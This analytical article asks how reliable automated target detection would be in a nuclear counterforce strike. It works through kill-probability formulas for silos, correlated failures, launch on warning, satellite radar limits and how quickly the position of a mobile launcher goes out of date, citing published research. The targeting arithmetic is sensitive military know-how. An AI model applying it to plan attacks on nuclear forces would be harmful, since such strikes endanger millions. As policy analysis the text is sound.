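# How reliable is automated target detection in a nuclear counterforce strike?

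## Counterforce strikes and the steps they depend on

A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the command system that controls them, meant to limit or prevent retaliation. Its targets include missile silos, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores, command posts and the vehicles that carry mobile missiles. Countervalue targeting instead threatens cities, industry and other things a society depends on, and it requires fewer and simpler weapons. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how nuclear-armed states choose their targets, notes that many counterforce targets are in or near cities and that either kind of attack would kill millions of people.

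Counterforce is current policy in the United States. The 2024 nuclear employment guidance, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, commits the military to keeping counterforce capabilities and states that the country does not rely on a "counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach". The strike plans are secret, so outsiders use published doctrine, physics and public counts of weapons to judge whether such a strike could work. They care most about the size of the retaliatory force, meaning the nuclear weapons that survive a first strike and can still be used.

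### How nuclear forces survive

An intercontinental missile silo is easy to find in satellite photographs, but its shaft is reinforced, so an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy the missile inside. If the attacker can do that, the missile can escape destruction only by being launched before the warhead arrives. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, simulates a US submarine-launched missile attack on China's new silo fields. It finds that no more than two or three of the Chinese missiles would survive unless China could launch them while the attack was on its way.

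Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers survive mainly because the attacker does not know where they are. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It is much easier to destroy than a silo, so it relies almost entirely on concealment and movement for protection. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists 180 mobile Yars and 18 mobile Topol-M launchers. These make up about 60 percent of Russia's land-based intercontinental launchers and account for roughly half of the warheads assigned to that force.

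Submarines have more room. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that US missile submarines can patrol an area of almost 300 million square kilometers and still reach Russia. Bombers on a runway are the most exposed of all. They survive by scattering to other airfields in a crisis or by taking off when warned of an attack.

Analysts disagree about how well these protections still work. *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that better remote sensing has undercut concealment. A review of the article on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF adds redundancy, a protection that neither trend removes as directly, because an attacker must succeed many times over against a state with many weapons of several types. Accuracy matters only once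 sensing has given the attacker a position to aim at.

### One launcher, seven steps

The strike chain is the series of steps from first search to final check. The US military calls its six-step version "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The phrase caught on partly because of General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted in 1996 that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes the remark as having become something of an unofficial slogan for the service. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, explains what each step requires. The doctrine is for conventional war, but the same logic applies to a nuclear strike, as the example of an imagined launcher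 shows.

The launcher has left its garrison after dark and driven 60 kilometers to a forest road. The attacker begins with search, choosing where and when to point sensors. Nobody can watch a whole country closely, so analysts narrow the area beforehand, for example to roads that can bear the launcher's weight. Under the doctrine, commanders likewise should not send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect.

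Detection means noticing a possible target, such as a bright, truck-sized return under the edge of the trees in a radar satellite image. Classification then means deciding whether the object is a launcher, an ordinary truck or a decoy. In the doctrine, classification belongs to the "fix" step, which must also produce a position precise enough to shoot at.

When the launcher moves off, the attacker has to track it, which means keeping an unbroken record of where that one vehicle is. If it enters a tunnel and three similar vehicles come out at the far end, the record breaks, and under the doctrine the attacker may have to repeat the fix and possibly the find. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) identifies the main obstacle to counterforce as finding and following launchers and submarines for long enough that a weapon can reach them.

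The next step is the decision to strike. In conventional operations, staff match a weapon to the target, check legal and other restrictions, and obtain approval, and the Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. A nuclear strike is harder because attacking one launcher alerts the crews of all the others. The leader therefore has to approve the whole target list at once, and every track on it must be good at the same moment.

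A ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to reach its target, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and a cruise missile takes hours. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour covers 20 kilometers in half an hour. The United States cannot correct the aim in flight because it has chosen not to equip its nuclear missiles to receive new information after launch, for fear that an opponent might interfere with the link.

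The last step is damage assessment, which means finding out what the strike destroyed. Satellites can locate a nuclear explosion and estimate its yield, which confirms that the warhead went off where intended but not that the launcher was there.

Software performs or assists with most of these steps. Classifying images is among the most mature uses of machine learning, and Fetter and Sankaran describe two related US efforts: Project Maven, which from 2017 applied algorithms to drone footage from Iraq and Syria, and a research program to detect signs of missile launch preparation in satellite images and other data. Software can also link successive sightings into a track and compare images from before and after an attack, and guidance computers steer the missile.

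Planners also use software to predict damage. Kristensen and colleagues explain that US planners multiply four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, arrives, functions, and then does the required damage. This calculation leaves out the chance that the target is still at the aim point. The omission hardly matters for a silo, but the location of a launcher on a forest road may be the largest uncertainty in the strike.

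The decision itself belongs to political leaders. Software reaches it indirectly, through the target list they see and the confidence attached to each entry.

### How good is good enough?

Suppose an opponent has 100 mobile launchers with three warheads each, and a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. On average, five launchers would survive. In a conventional air campaign this would be a great success, and aircraft would return for the rest the next day. In a nuclear war, those five launchers would carry 15 warheads. If each warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, the tentative figure for the Yars in the Bulletin's table, it is several times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

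If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. For an even chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 percent against each one. Both figures assume that the launchers' fates are independent, so that no shared fault saves many of them at once. Even in the CSIS model, where China's silos fare badly, two or three intercontinental missiles survive, enough to destroy at least one city.

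How strict the standard is depends on what the attacker wants. A government that believed nuclear war was certain might prefer five surviving enemy launchers to 100, and limiting damage in this way is part of the purpose of counterforce. If the government could still choose whether to go to war, it would have to compare five surviving launchers with no nuclear war.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models a Soviet strike on Chinese forces in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and finds China's ability to retaliate far from assured in every case. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The inference is reasonable for those years, but a state may also accept a weak force because it cannot yet afford a better one, and China's large silo program since then suggests that its leaders wanted a stronger one.

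### Three kinds of uncertainty

A claim such as "the system finds 95 percent of launchers" can be wrong in different ways, and more testing corrects only some of these errors.

Random error is the scatter that remains when conditions stay the same, such as noise in a radar image or the spread of warheads around an aim point. Testers can measure it by repeating trials. If a system finds 95 of 100 launchers on a test range, its true rate under those conditions probably lies between about 89 and 98 percent, and testing more launchers would narrow that estimate. But the very high success rates that a disarming strike needs are hard to confirm this way. To show with 95 percent confidence that a success rate exceeds 99.3 percent, testers would need more than 400 trials in a row without a failure.

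Other errors come from untested conditions. Designers had prepared the Patriot missile-defense system for an advanced tactical missile, but the missiles it faced in the 1991 Gulf War broke up in flight and shed debris that confused its software. Engineers had to make eleven software modifications before it worked against them, as Fetter and Sankaran recount. They conclude that a nuclear counterforce operation leaves no time for such repairs and has to be right the first time. Nobody has run the full strike chain against a nuclear-armed opponent's dispersed forces, so some of the conditions are bound to be new.

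The opponent causes the remaining errors deliberately. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a program to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked from the outside like a common semi-truck, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet highways. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the best satellite images would not have been enough to distinguish the two. An opponent may also keep its full set of decoys, jammers and disguises out of peacetime exercises, which leaves the attacker with no data for testing its algorithms against them. Crews who have never rehearsed a deception at full scale cannot be sure that it will work, but the opponent needs it to work for only a few launchers.

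### Garrison and dispersal

A mobile launcher can go from an easy target to a very hard one within days if it leaves its garrison. In peacetime, most mobile launchers sit in garrisons whose locations are public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated that China has about 28 launchers for its DF-41 missile by counting the garages at their bases. A garage count shows how many launchers a base can hold but gives little information about which garages are occupied at a given time. Still, an attacker who struck without warning could aim at the garages and skip most of the search.

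In a crisis, mobile launchers leave their garrisons, bombers move to other airfields and submarines leave port. The attacker then has to find individual vehicles in open country instead of striking known locations. A high success rate against garrisons is therefore almost no evidence of success against a dispersed force, and any estimate of counterforce reliability needs to include the force's alert level.

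Dispersing launchers from their bases is itself dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even without continuous tracking, if satellites can detect preparations to leave, an attacker may believe it has little time left to strike. Detecting these preparations is also much easier for software than tracking launchers continuously, because it only has to notice change at a known site. But an exercise and a real dispersal can look alike for the first hour.

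### Crisis stability and launch on warning

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, or believes it would. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite. He argued that a balance is stable only if neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Belief matters because a government that overrates its own detection software may think a first strike would succeed when it would fail, and one that overrates its opponent's software may fear an attack that nobody is planning.

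Launch on warning means firing one's missiles after an attack is detected but before it arrives. This would spare silo missiles the losses calculated in the CSIS model, but it leaves very little time to decide. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that the US president must give the order at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands for all the silo missiles to escape. In their example of a Russian ballistic missile attack, this leaves about 14 minutes after radar confirms the satellite detection.

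China appears to be moving the same way. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report, as summarized in the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, describes Chinese progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" and a December 2024 test that launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks the safeguard of confirming an alarm with two different kinds of sensor. Its absence would raise the risk of a launch on a false alarm.

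### Finding targets, warning of attack, ordering a launch

Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons often runs together three tasks whose errors have quite different consequences.

| Task | Result of a miss | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Target detection | A launcher survives and can fire | A warhead goes to a truck or a decoy |
| Early warning | Missiles arrive before anyone can respond | Leaders may retaliate for an attack that never happened |
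| Automated launch | A valid order does not reach the weapons | Weapons fire without a valid order |

Early warning systems look for incoming missiles, which are hot and bright as they rise and are not disguised. The task is still difficult because of background noise and the consequences of a mistake. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the procedures that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. They divide the work into detecting an event against noise such as aurora and solar glare, judging whether it is a threat, and notifying commanders. Operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, though never to zero, and they set it differently for different users. For short-range missiles in a regional war, the command accepts more false reports in exchange for speed because the usual response is to take shelter, but warning of a strategic attack has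 to be unambiguous because the response might be a nuclear launch.

Automated launch covers the steps after a warning or an order, and it need not use machine learning. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations have used rule-based automation for decades. Such systems can be very reliable in situations their designers foresaw but often perform poorly in new ones. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. They expected the states most willing to take that risk to be those most afraid of losing their retaliatory force to an enemy's first strike.

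## Destroying a target whose position is known

An attacker targeting a missile silo can skip most of the search and tracking. Success depends on whether a warhead arrives, works and explodes close enough to the silo to destroy it.

Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. The lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion destroys the target, and it depends on both the power of the weapon and the strength of the silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that a missile that can threaten one silo may not be able to threaten a much harder one built by the opponent. Weapon reliability is the chance that a weapon launches, flies and detonates as designed. The official US definition, which Hayes (2026) quotes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, excludes anything the enemy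 does to stop the weapon. Kill probability is the chance that one weapon sent at a target destroys it, calculated by combining these quantities.

For a weapon that works, the standard formula is:

chance of destroying the target = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the target is 0.5, because by definition half of all warheads land within the CEP. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the chance of a miss falls to 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. At three times the CEP it is 0.2 percent. Raising the yield helps much less, because the lethal radius grows only with roughly the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP therefore does about as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Accuracy hardly matters against a city, but Scientific American (1983) called it decisive against hardened targets such as silos.

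The formula assumes warheads scatter evenly in all directions, in a bell-shaped pattern centered exactly on the target. It also assumes a silo always fails inside the lethal radius and always survives outside it. US planners use a finer method that allows for uncertainty in how a structure responds, but they must still estimate the strength of an opponent's silos.

### Two weapons for each silo

Suppose the lethal radius is twice the CEP, so that a working weapon has a 0.94 chance of destroying its silo. If 85 percent of the weapons work, the kill probability is 0.94 × 0.85, or 0.80. If one weapon were aimed at each of 100 silos, about 20 silos would survive.

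A second weapon has the same 0.80 chance against any silo that survived the first. If the two weapons fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. The pair then has a 0.96 chance of destroying the silo, and about four of the 100 silos survive. The attacker would destroy all 100 only about 1.7 percent of the time.

With perfect accuracy, every working weapon would destroy its silo. But 15 percent of the weapons would still break down, so about two silos would survive even with two weapons aimed at each.

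### What better accuracy changed

Lieber and Press used calculations of this kind in their 2017 article to compare the US force of 1985 with the modern one. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, their shorter 2018 version for physicists, estimates that the best land-based US warhead of 1985 had a 54 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a submarine-launched warhead less than a 10 percent chance. For modern warheads, the estimates are about 75 percent from land and 80 percent from submarines. Guidance improved for both, and submar-launched warheads gained most because crews could use satellite navigation to find their submarine's exact position before firing.

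They then imagine an attack on 200 hardened silos with two warheads for each. The land-based force of 1985 would leave 42 silos intact, which matches the calculation for independent weapons (0.46 × 0.46 × 200). They write that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy every silo.

That last result does not follow from the figures for single warheads. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, and each warhead had an independent 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying its target, 8 to 13 silos would survive. The result of no surviving silos therefore seems to depend on other improvements that Lieber and Press count. These include a fuze that corrects some misses by changing the height of the explosion, and rapid retargeting, in which crews who detect a missile failure assign its target to a reserve missile. Lieber and Press do not know whether US war plans make full use of retargeting.

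The inputs are uncertain too. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by the same two scholars, puts a modern submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo at about 90 percent instead of 80. With two warheads per silo, that difference alone reduces the number of surviving silos from eight to two.

Missiles are now accurate enough that most of the remaining failures are breakdowns. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) summarizes the reviewed article's finding that roughly a quarter of the land-based missiles of 1985, and virtually all the submarine missiles, would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it, while none would today. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez, 2019) quotes Lieber and Press, who still expect modern missiles to miss or fail 20 to 30 percent of the time.

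Their model leaves out the skill of the attacking forces, mistakes in target intelligence and the possibility that the opponent launches on warning. They present it mainly as evidence of a trend, and it is convincing for that purpose because a smaller CEP has to raise the kill probability. The claim that no silo would survive depends on far more than accuracy.

### Why outsiders and planners trust this step most

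Delivery is still the best-measured part of the strike chain, because the military regularly fires missiles with dummy warheads and records where they land. A silo cannot move or change its appearance between the last satellite photograph and the attack. Much of the remaining error in where warheads land is random scatter, which an attacker can offset with a second weapon.

Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the June 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that governs these tests. Initial tests of a new weapon must establish its reliability and CEP to a set precision. In later years, the services must run enough tests to detect a given decline from the previous year's figures. Over the long term, the test weapons should form a random sample of the deployed force, whereas nobody can randomly sample the ways an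 opponent might hide a launcher. The services also record why each failure happened.

Small samples still leave a wide margin of error. If 17 of 20 test missiles work, the best estimate of reliability is 85 percent, as in the example, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. Across that range, between 1 and 17 of the 100 silos would survive the attack. The services can narrow the range by pooling results over many years and adding ground tests, though the missiles may have aged since the older tests. Strategic Command blacked out the required test numbers before releasing the document, so outsiders cannot calculate the real margin.

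### Faults that many weapons share

Multiplying 0.20 by 0.20 gives the probability that both weapons fail only if their failures are independent. A correlated error violates that assumption because it affects many weapons at once.

Test flights could hide a systematic error because they follow a different route from wartime flights. US land-based missiles are tested from California to a point in the Pacific, and Feiveson points out in *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons* that engineers can gradually correct for the geophysical anomalies along that path. In a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, where an uncorrected anomaly could push all of them off course in the same direction. Satellites have since mapped the Earth's gravity in much greater detail, so such an error is probably smaller now.

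A design fault in a fuze or in guidance software could affect every weapon of a type. Sending two different types at each silo would reduce this risk unless they share the faulty part. The opponent and the weather can also cause shared errors. Lieber and Press (2016) acknowledge in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that jamming, active defenses and even storms can make wartime accuracy worse than usual.

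The table below changes one assumption of the silo example at a time.

| Assumption changed | Kill probability of one weapon | Survivors of 100 silos after two weapons each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 4 |
| Accuracy is perfect | 0.85 | 2 |
| The whole pattern of warheads shifts by one CEP | 0.68 | 10 |
| The lethal radius is a quarter smaller than planned | 0.67 | 11 |
| There is a 1-in-20 chance that a fault seen only in war disables every weapon | 0.76 | 9 on average: usually 4, otherwise 100 |

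The last row is the most difficult for a planner because it includes a 5 percent chance of destroying nothing and facing the whole opposing force, even though the average looks tolerable.

Extra warheads can also fail to make up for mistakes about a target's hardness. Rodriguez describes a 2001 model by the Natural Resources Defense Council in which an attack with 720 warheads severely damaged all but 24 of Russia's 360 silos. Another 360 warheads severely damaged only seven more. If each extra warhead had been as effective as the earlier ones, about six silos would have escaped severe damage instead of 17. One likely explanation is that most of the remaining silos were of the hardest types, which another warhead was also unlikely to damage severely.

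Warheads can also interfere with one another, an effect planners call fratricide. The radiation, heat and blast from one warhead can destroy or deflect another that follows too closely. A warhead that arrives several seconds later may have to pass through dust thrown up by the first, and at its speed even small particles can destroy it. For decades, this made it hardly worthwhile to aim more than two warheads at a silo.

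Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has removed the problem. A missile that breaks down generally never reaches the target area, so it raises no dust there, and a warhead that hits has already destroyed the silo. Only a near miss shields the silo with dust, and near misses have almost disappeared. This reasoning holds for a single silo, but in a field of silos, each hit also throws up dust that warheads bound for neighboring silos may have to fly through. The effect depends on the spacing of the silos and the timing of the attack. Estimates of it rest on calculation and on data from atmospheric nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up by treaty in 1963.

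No state has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once. The Chinese test of December 2024 involved only several. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 models of a US-Soviet nuclear exchange and found that their predictions of how well a counterforce attack would work varied enormously. He attributed the variation partly to uncertainty about how reliable and accurate missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch, and thought that most published estimates greatly exaggerated what American missile forces would lose.

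Such estimates nevertheless influenced policy. Critics of the SALT II arms control treaty argued that a Soviet strike could leave the United States unable to attack Soviet silos and afraid to attack Soviet cities. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), this perceived weakness significantly influenced the US decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive a first strike and hit Soviet silos in return.

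### What the reliability figures omit

Hayes thinks the testing instruction may encourage false confidence. The instruction requires the services to measure how reliably crews receive a valid launch order and carry out every step needed to release a weapon. But this figure is not used to calculate weapon reliability or the probability that a warhead arrives. In Hayes's example, a missile is 90 percent reliable and its crew has an 85 percent chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The chance of success is therefore 76.5 percent, but the planning figure would still be 90 percent. Communications failures could also be correlated, since one broken link may cut off a whole group of missiles.

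Strategic Command prefers tests that run from the order to the end of the flight. Where that is impractical, it lets the services divide the mission into phases and score each separately. Separate scoring can miss faults that appear only when the phases interact. Services that cannot run enough tests may ask for a waiver if they explain the added risk. Each service chooses its own method of calculating how well orders get through.

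General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why. Hayes also cites Ashton Carter, a physicist and later US defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that no single probability could usefully describe communications under nuclear attack, because links would fail and perhaps recover during the attack. Hayes concludes from this that precise-looking figures may create an illusion of control and make a president more willing to act.

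The missing factor is real, and the instruction states it openly, but it probably matters less for a first strike than for retaliation. A state that attacks in peacetime sends its orders over an intact network, in conditions fairly close to those of the tests. The problem Carter describes begins once warheads or other weapons are damaging the command system. Hayes's warning that a reliability figure could sway a president is plausible, but Hayes gives no case of this happening.

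### An empty silo

All these calculations assume that the missile is still in its silo when the warhead arrives. Von Hippel (2017) writes in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* that a missile fired from the North Atlantic off Norway could reach Moscow in about 10 minutes. He argues that the threat of a counterforce attack gives the other side a reason to launch on warning within that time. Lieber and Press reply in effect that submarines shorten the warning time, because they can fire from close range and unpredictable places.

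An attacker can test its missiles but not the decision an opposing leader will make in those minutes. In the example with two weapons per silo, a 1-in-10 chance that the opponent launches everything in time raises the average number of surviving missiles from 4 to about 14, a larger effect than that of any fault in the table. With the same chance of launch, the average would be 10 even if every weapon worked and hit its target.

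## Seeing a target and keeping it in view

A silo doesn't move, so a year-old satellite photograph is good enough to aim at it, but to hit a mobile launcher or a submarine, the attacker needs a position that is still right when the weapon arrives. Because detection software can only work with what the sensor records, the target has to reflect or emit something the sensor can distinguish from the background, and the sensor has to observe it again before it has moved far.

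### Light, radar and radio

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a mostly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of all hours over land, and for far fewer in some places and seasons. Fetter and Sankaran also checked hourly weather records for 2021 at two US submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. That is close to the roughly 71 hours (0.3^4 of a year) expected if conditions at each site were independent. On the same assumption, eight such sites would be visible together for about 35 minutes a year.

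Imaging radar sends out its own radio pulses and works at night and through cloud. No satellite can carry an antenna large enough to make a sharp picture at radar wavelengths, so the radar records echoes from many points along its orbit, and a computer combines them as if they had come from one very long antenna. The radar can hold its beam on one place for a detailed image or sweep a wide strip for a coarse one.

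Operators of optical satellites face a similar choice. The US company Planet has more than 150 small Dove satellites that photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 meters, and 21 SkySats that photograph selected places about six times a day at 0.5 meters. Defense One (2026) reported that its competitor Vantor plans to expand its fleet of 10 satellites five-fold, with a resolution of 20 centimeters, and to add two dozen satellites that take less detailed images but revisit places more often. The full constellation is due after 2029.

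How useful a given resolution is depends on the size of the target. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile is 18 meters long and 2.5 meters wide. The table shows how many pixels such a vehicle would fill if each pixel covered a width of ground equal to the resolution.

| Resolution | Example | Pixels on the launcher |
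|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Seasat, the first imaging-radar satellite (1978) | Less than 1 |
| 4 m | Dove (optical) | About 3 |
| 1 m | Radar satellites proposed in the United States in 2007 | 45 |
| 0.5 m | SkySat (optical) | 180 |
| 0.25 m | ICEYE, a commercial radar satellite | 720 |

Three pixels may be enough to show that something large is on a road, but not enough to tell a launcher from a timber truck. An attacker therefore has to search widely with coarse images and then use a sharper sensor to check anything that might be a launcher, and each check takes time.

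Imaging radar can also reveal where a vehicle has been. Analysts compare two radar images taken from the same orbit on different dates to find what changed. In an example from Carnegie Corporation of New York, the comparison shows that the roads into a facility were disturbed, which an ordinary photograph does not show. Such traces can narrow a search, but the vehicle may have left days earlier.

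Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in the frequency of an echo when an object moves toward or away from the radar. A processor removes the echoes of the stationary ground and keeps the rest. This is much harder from orbit than from an aircraft, because the satellite's own motion shifts the echo of everything below it. A launcher driving at 20 kilometers an hour moves at roughly a thousandth of the satellite's speed. If the launcher drives much slower, the processor can't separate its echo from the ground's.

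Every such radar therefore has a minimum detectable speed. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite detected passenger cars moving at 8 kilometers an hour, and Li assumed a limit of 2.4 kilometers an hour for a planned US system. Only speed along the line between the vehicle and the radar counts, and a launcher that is parked or driving at right angles to that line has none. If a launcher near the radar's horizon drove at 20 kilometers an hour in random directions, a radar with a limit of 2.4 kilometers an hour would lose it about 8 percent of the time for this reason alone. A radar with a limit of 8 kilometers an hour would lose it about a quarter of the time.

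Radar that detects moving vehicles loses a launcher when it stops, but the attacker can keep tracking it if the radar can switch immediately to imaging mode, which shows parked vehicles. Imaging radar smears a moving vehicle or shows it in the wrong place, so the attacker needs both modes. A crew can make the attacker lose the launcher during the switch by parking under trees or beside similar trucks.

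Satellites that intercept radio signals can locate a transmitter by comparing how its signal reaches several of them. They can monitor large areas, and a distinctive signal may identify the vehicle, whereas radar may show only a moving dot. But this method works only if the crew transmits. Fetter and Sankaran note that crews can communicate by land line, laser or very short bursts, and a crew can receive a launch order without transmitting at all.

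### From 21 satellites to hundreds

In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office examined whether radar satellites could follow mobile launchers. The study covered four constellations of between five and 21 satellites, according to SpaceNews. The most capable, with 21 satellites, would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years, according to Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the results.

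That system could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time at 1-meter resolution, and would have responded to a request in seven minutes on average. In moving-target mode, under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. The United States would have needed 88 satellites to reach 75 percent coverage with imaging radar at 1-meter resolution, or 300 at 0.1-meter resolution. Via Satellite (2007) reported that none of the constellations could have watched a region continuously, because satellites in low orbit cannot stay over a target.

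CBO also considered an easier case, in which the launcher reveals its position by firing. According to SpaceNews, 35 to 45 satellites would have had a 95 percent chance of locating it. CBO assumed that the launcher would drive off about five minutes later, after which it would be almost impossible to tell from other vehicles nearby.

These figures are now out of date, mainly because radar satellites have become much smaller. CBO estimated that an additional satellite would cost about $1 billion. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran counted 18 in its constellation in 2024. But each has only about a hundredth of the surveillance capacity of a satellite in the CBO study. A hundred would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, so before adjusting for inflation, the price of surveying a given area has fallen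 by half at most. The main gain is that a hundred small satellites pass over a place far more often than one large satellite does.

The commercial constellations are growing quickly. ICEYE's *Beyond the World's Largest SAR Constellation* announced plans to launch more than 20 satellites a year from 2025. eoPortal's *Umbra SAR* describes the 70-kilogram radar satellites that the US company Umbra operates for government and commercial customers. Both companies sell images. Moving-target radar needs more power, a larger antenna and more computing than imaging radar.

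Much less is public about government systems. The US Air Force retired the last of its JSTARS moving-target radar aircraft in 2023, and the US Space Force has been developing satellites to take over part of their work. According to Fetter and Sankaran, China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use space for military surveillance and targeting. Neither government publishes how many radar satellites it has or the minimum speed at which they can detect a moving vehicle.

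One Chinese satellite addresses the gaps between passes by orbiting at 35,800 kilometers, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over the same region. Chen reported in *3 satellites to track all?* that this satellite, Ludi Tance 4-01, the first imaging-radar satellite in geosynchronous orbit, had followed a Japanese-flagged oil tanker in the South China Sea. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so at that height it is about 27,000 times weaker than at 2,800 kilometers, the maximum range in Li's model. The tanker was also about 340 meters long, or 19 times the length of a DF-31 launcher, and had only water around it. Following it is therefore weak evidence that the same satellite could follow a launcher through a forest.

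### How quickly a sighting goes stale

Suppose a satellite detects a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometers an hour in any direction. After five minutes, it could be anywhere within 3.3 kilometers of the sighting, a circle of about 35 square kilometers. After 30 minutes, the radius is 20 kilometers and the area is about 1,257 square kilometers, so a delay six times as long makes the area 36 times as large.

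The table compares these areas with the area over which a weapon can destroy a launcher, about 80 square kilometers (a circle with a radius of 5 kilometers).

| Age of the sighting on impact | Farthest the launcher can have gone | Area to cover | Area divided by that of one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 0.4 |
| 14 minutes | 9.3 km | 274 km² | 3.4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 16 |
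| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 km² | 63 |

A sighting keeps aging until the weapon arrives. If a report is five minutes old when it reaches the leader, the decision takes five minutes and the missile flies for 20, the sighting is 30 minutes old on impact. Better sensors can shorten only the delay before the report reaches the leader. Even if the attacker had live video of the launcher up to the moment of firing, after a 20-minute flight the launcher could be somewhere within a circle of about 560 square kilometers.

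Roads reduce the area the attacker has to cover, sometimes greatly. A launcher on a single forest road with no turnings can be at most 20 kilometers away in either direction, so four weapons, each with a radius of 5 kilometers, would be enough to cover the 40 kilometers of road. The advantage nearly disappears in a denser network. At the Chinese average Li used, 0.17 kilometers of road per square kilometer, the 30-minute circle would contain about 214 kilometers of road. Covering those roads would take about 21 weapons, compared with about 25 for the entire circle under Li's method, which allows for overlap.

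Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need at least several warheads, and up to a dozen, for each launcher confined to one road. If the launcher can choose among several roads or drive off-road, the attacker would need at least several dozen.

Li's own calculation uses a submarine-launched missile with a flight time of 14 minutes and a 100-kiloton warhead that destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometers. If the launcher moves at 20 kilometers an hour, the attacker needs two to four warheads to destroy it, depending on the density of the roads. At 40 kilometers an hour the attacker needs 8 to 16, and at 90, which Li considers technically challenging for such a vehicle, 40 to 80. Li assumed that China would have 20 of these launchers and concluded that the large US arsenal of the time could destroy them all if the United States knew where each one was at the start.

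The conclusion depends on the size of both forces. Attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers with 8 to 16 warheads each would take roughly 1,600 to 3,200 warheads, more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side before it expired in February 2026. Still, Li is right that to protect its launchers, a small force has to hide them as well as move them.

### Losing the track

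Li therefore modeled whether radar satellites could follow a launcher from one hiding place to the next. The model has 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers, based on published plans for a US system. Each can observe a given place for up to 13 minutes before the next one takes over. The launcher moves in weather too bad for cameras and drives at 20 kilometers an hour, the speed limit on China's lowest grade of standard road in uneven terrain.

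Buildings, hills and trees can hide a launcher from a radar satellite even if its crew does nothing unusual. Three-story buildings close to the road block the radar unless the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon. Moving-target radar also has a blind zone directly beneath the satellite, which leaves a narrow band of usable angles. Li estimates that a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher on such a street, and slightly more than one in four on a road between steep hills. On a road with trees on both sides, the chance is almost zero at the short wavelength Li assumes. Longer wavelengths penetrate leaves better but generally produce coarser images.

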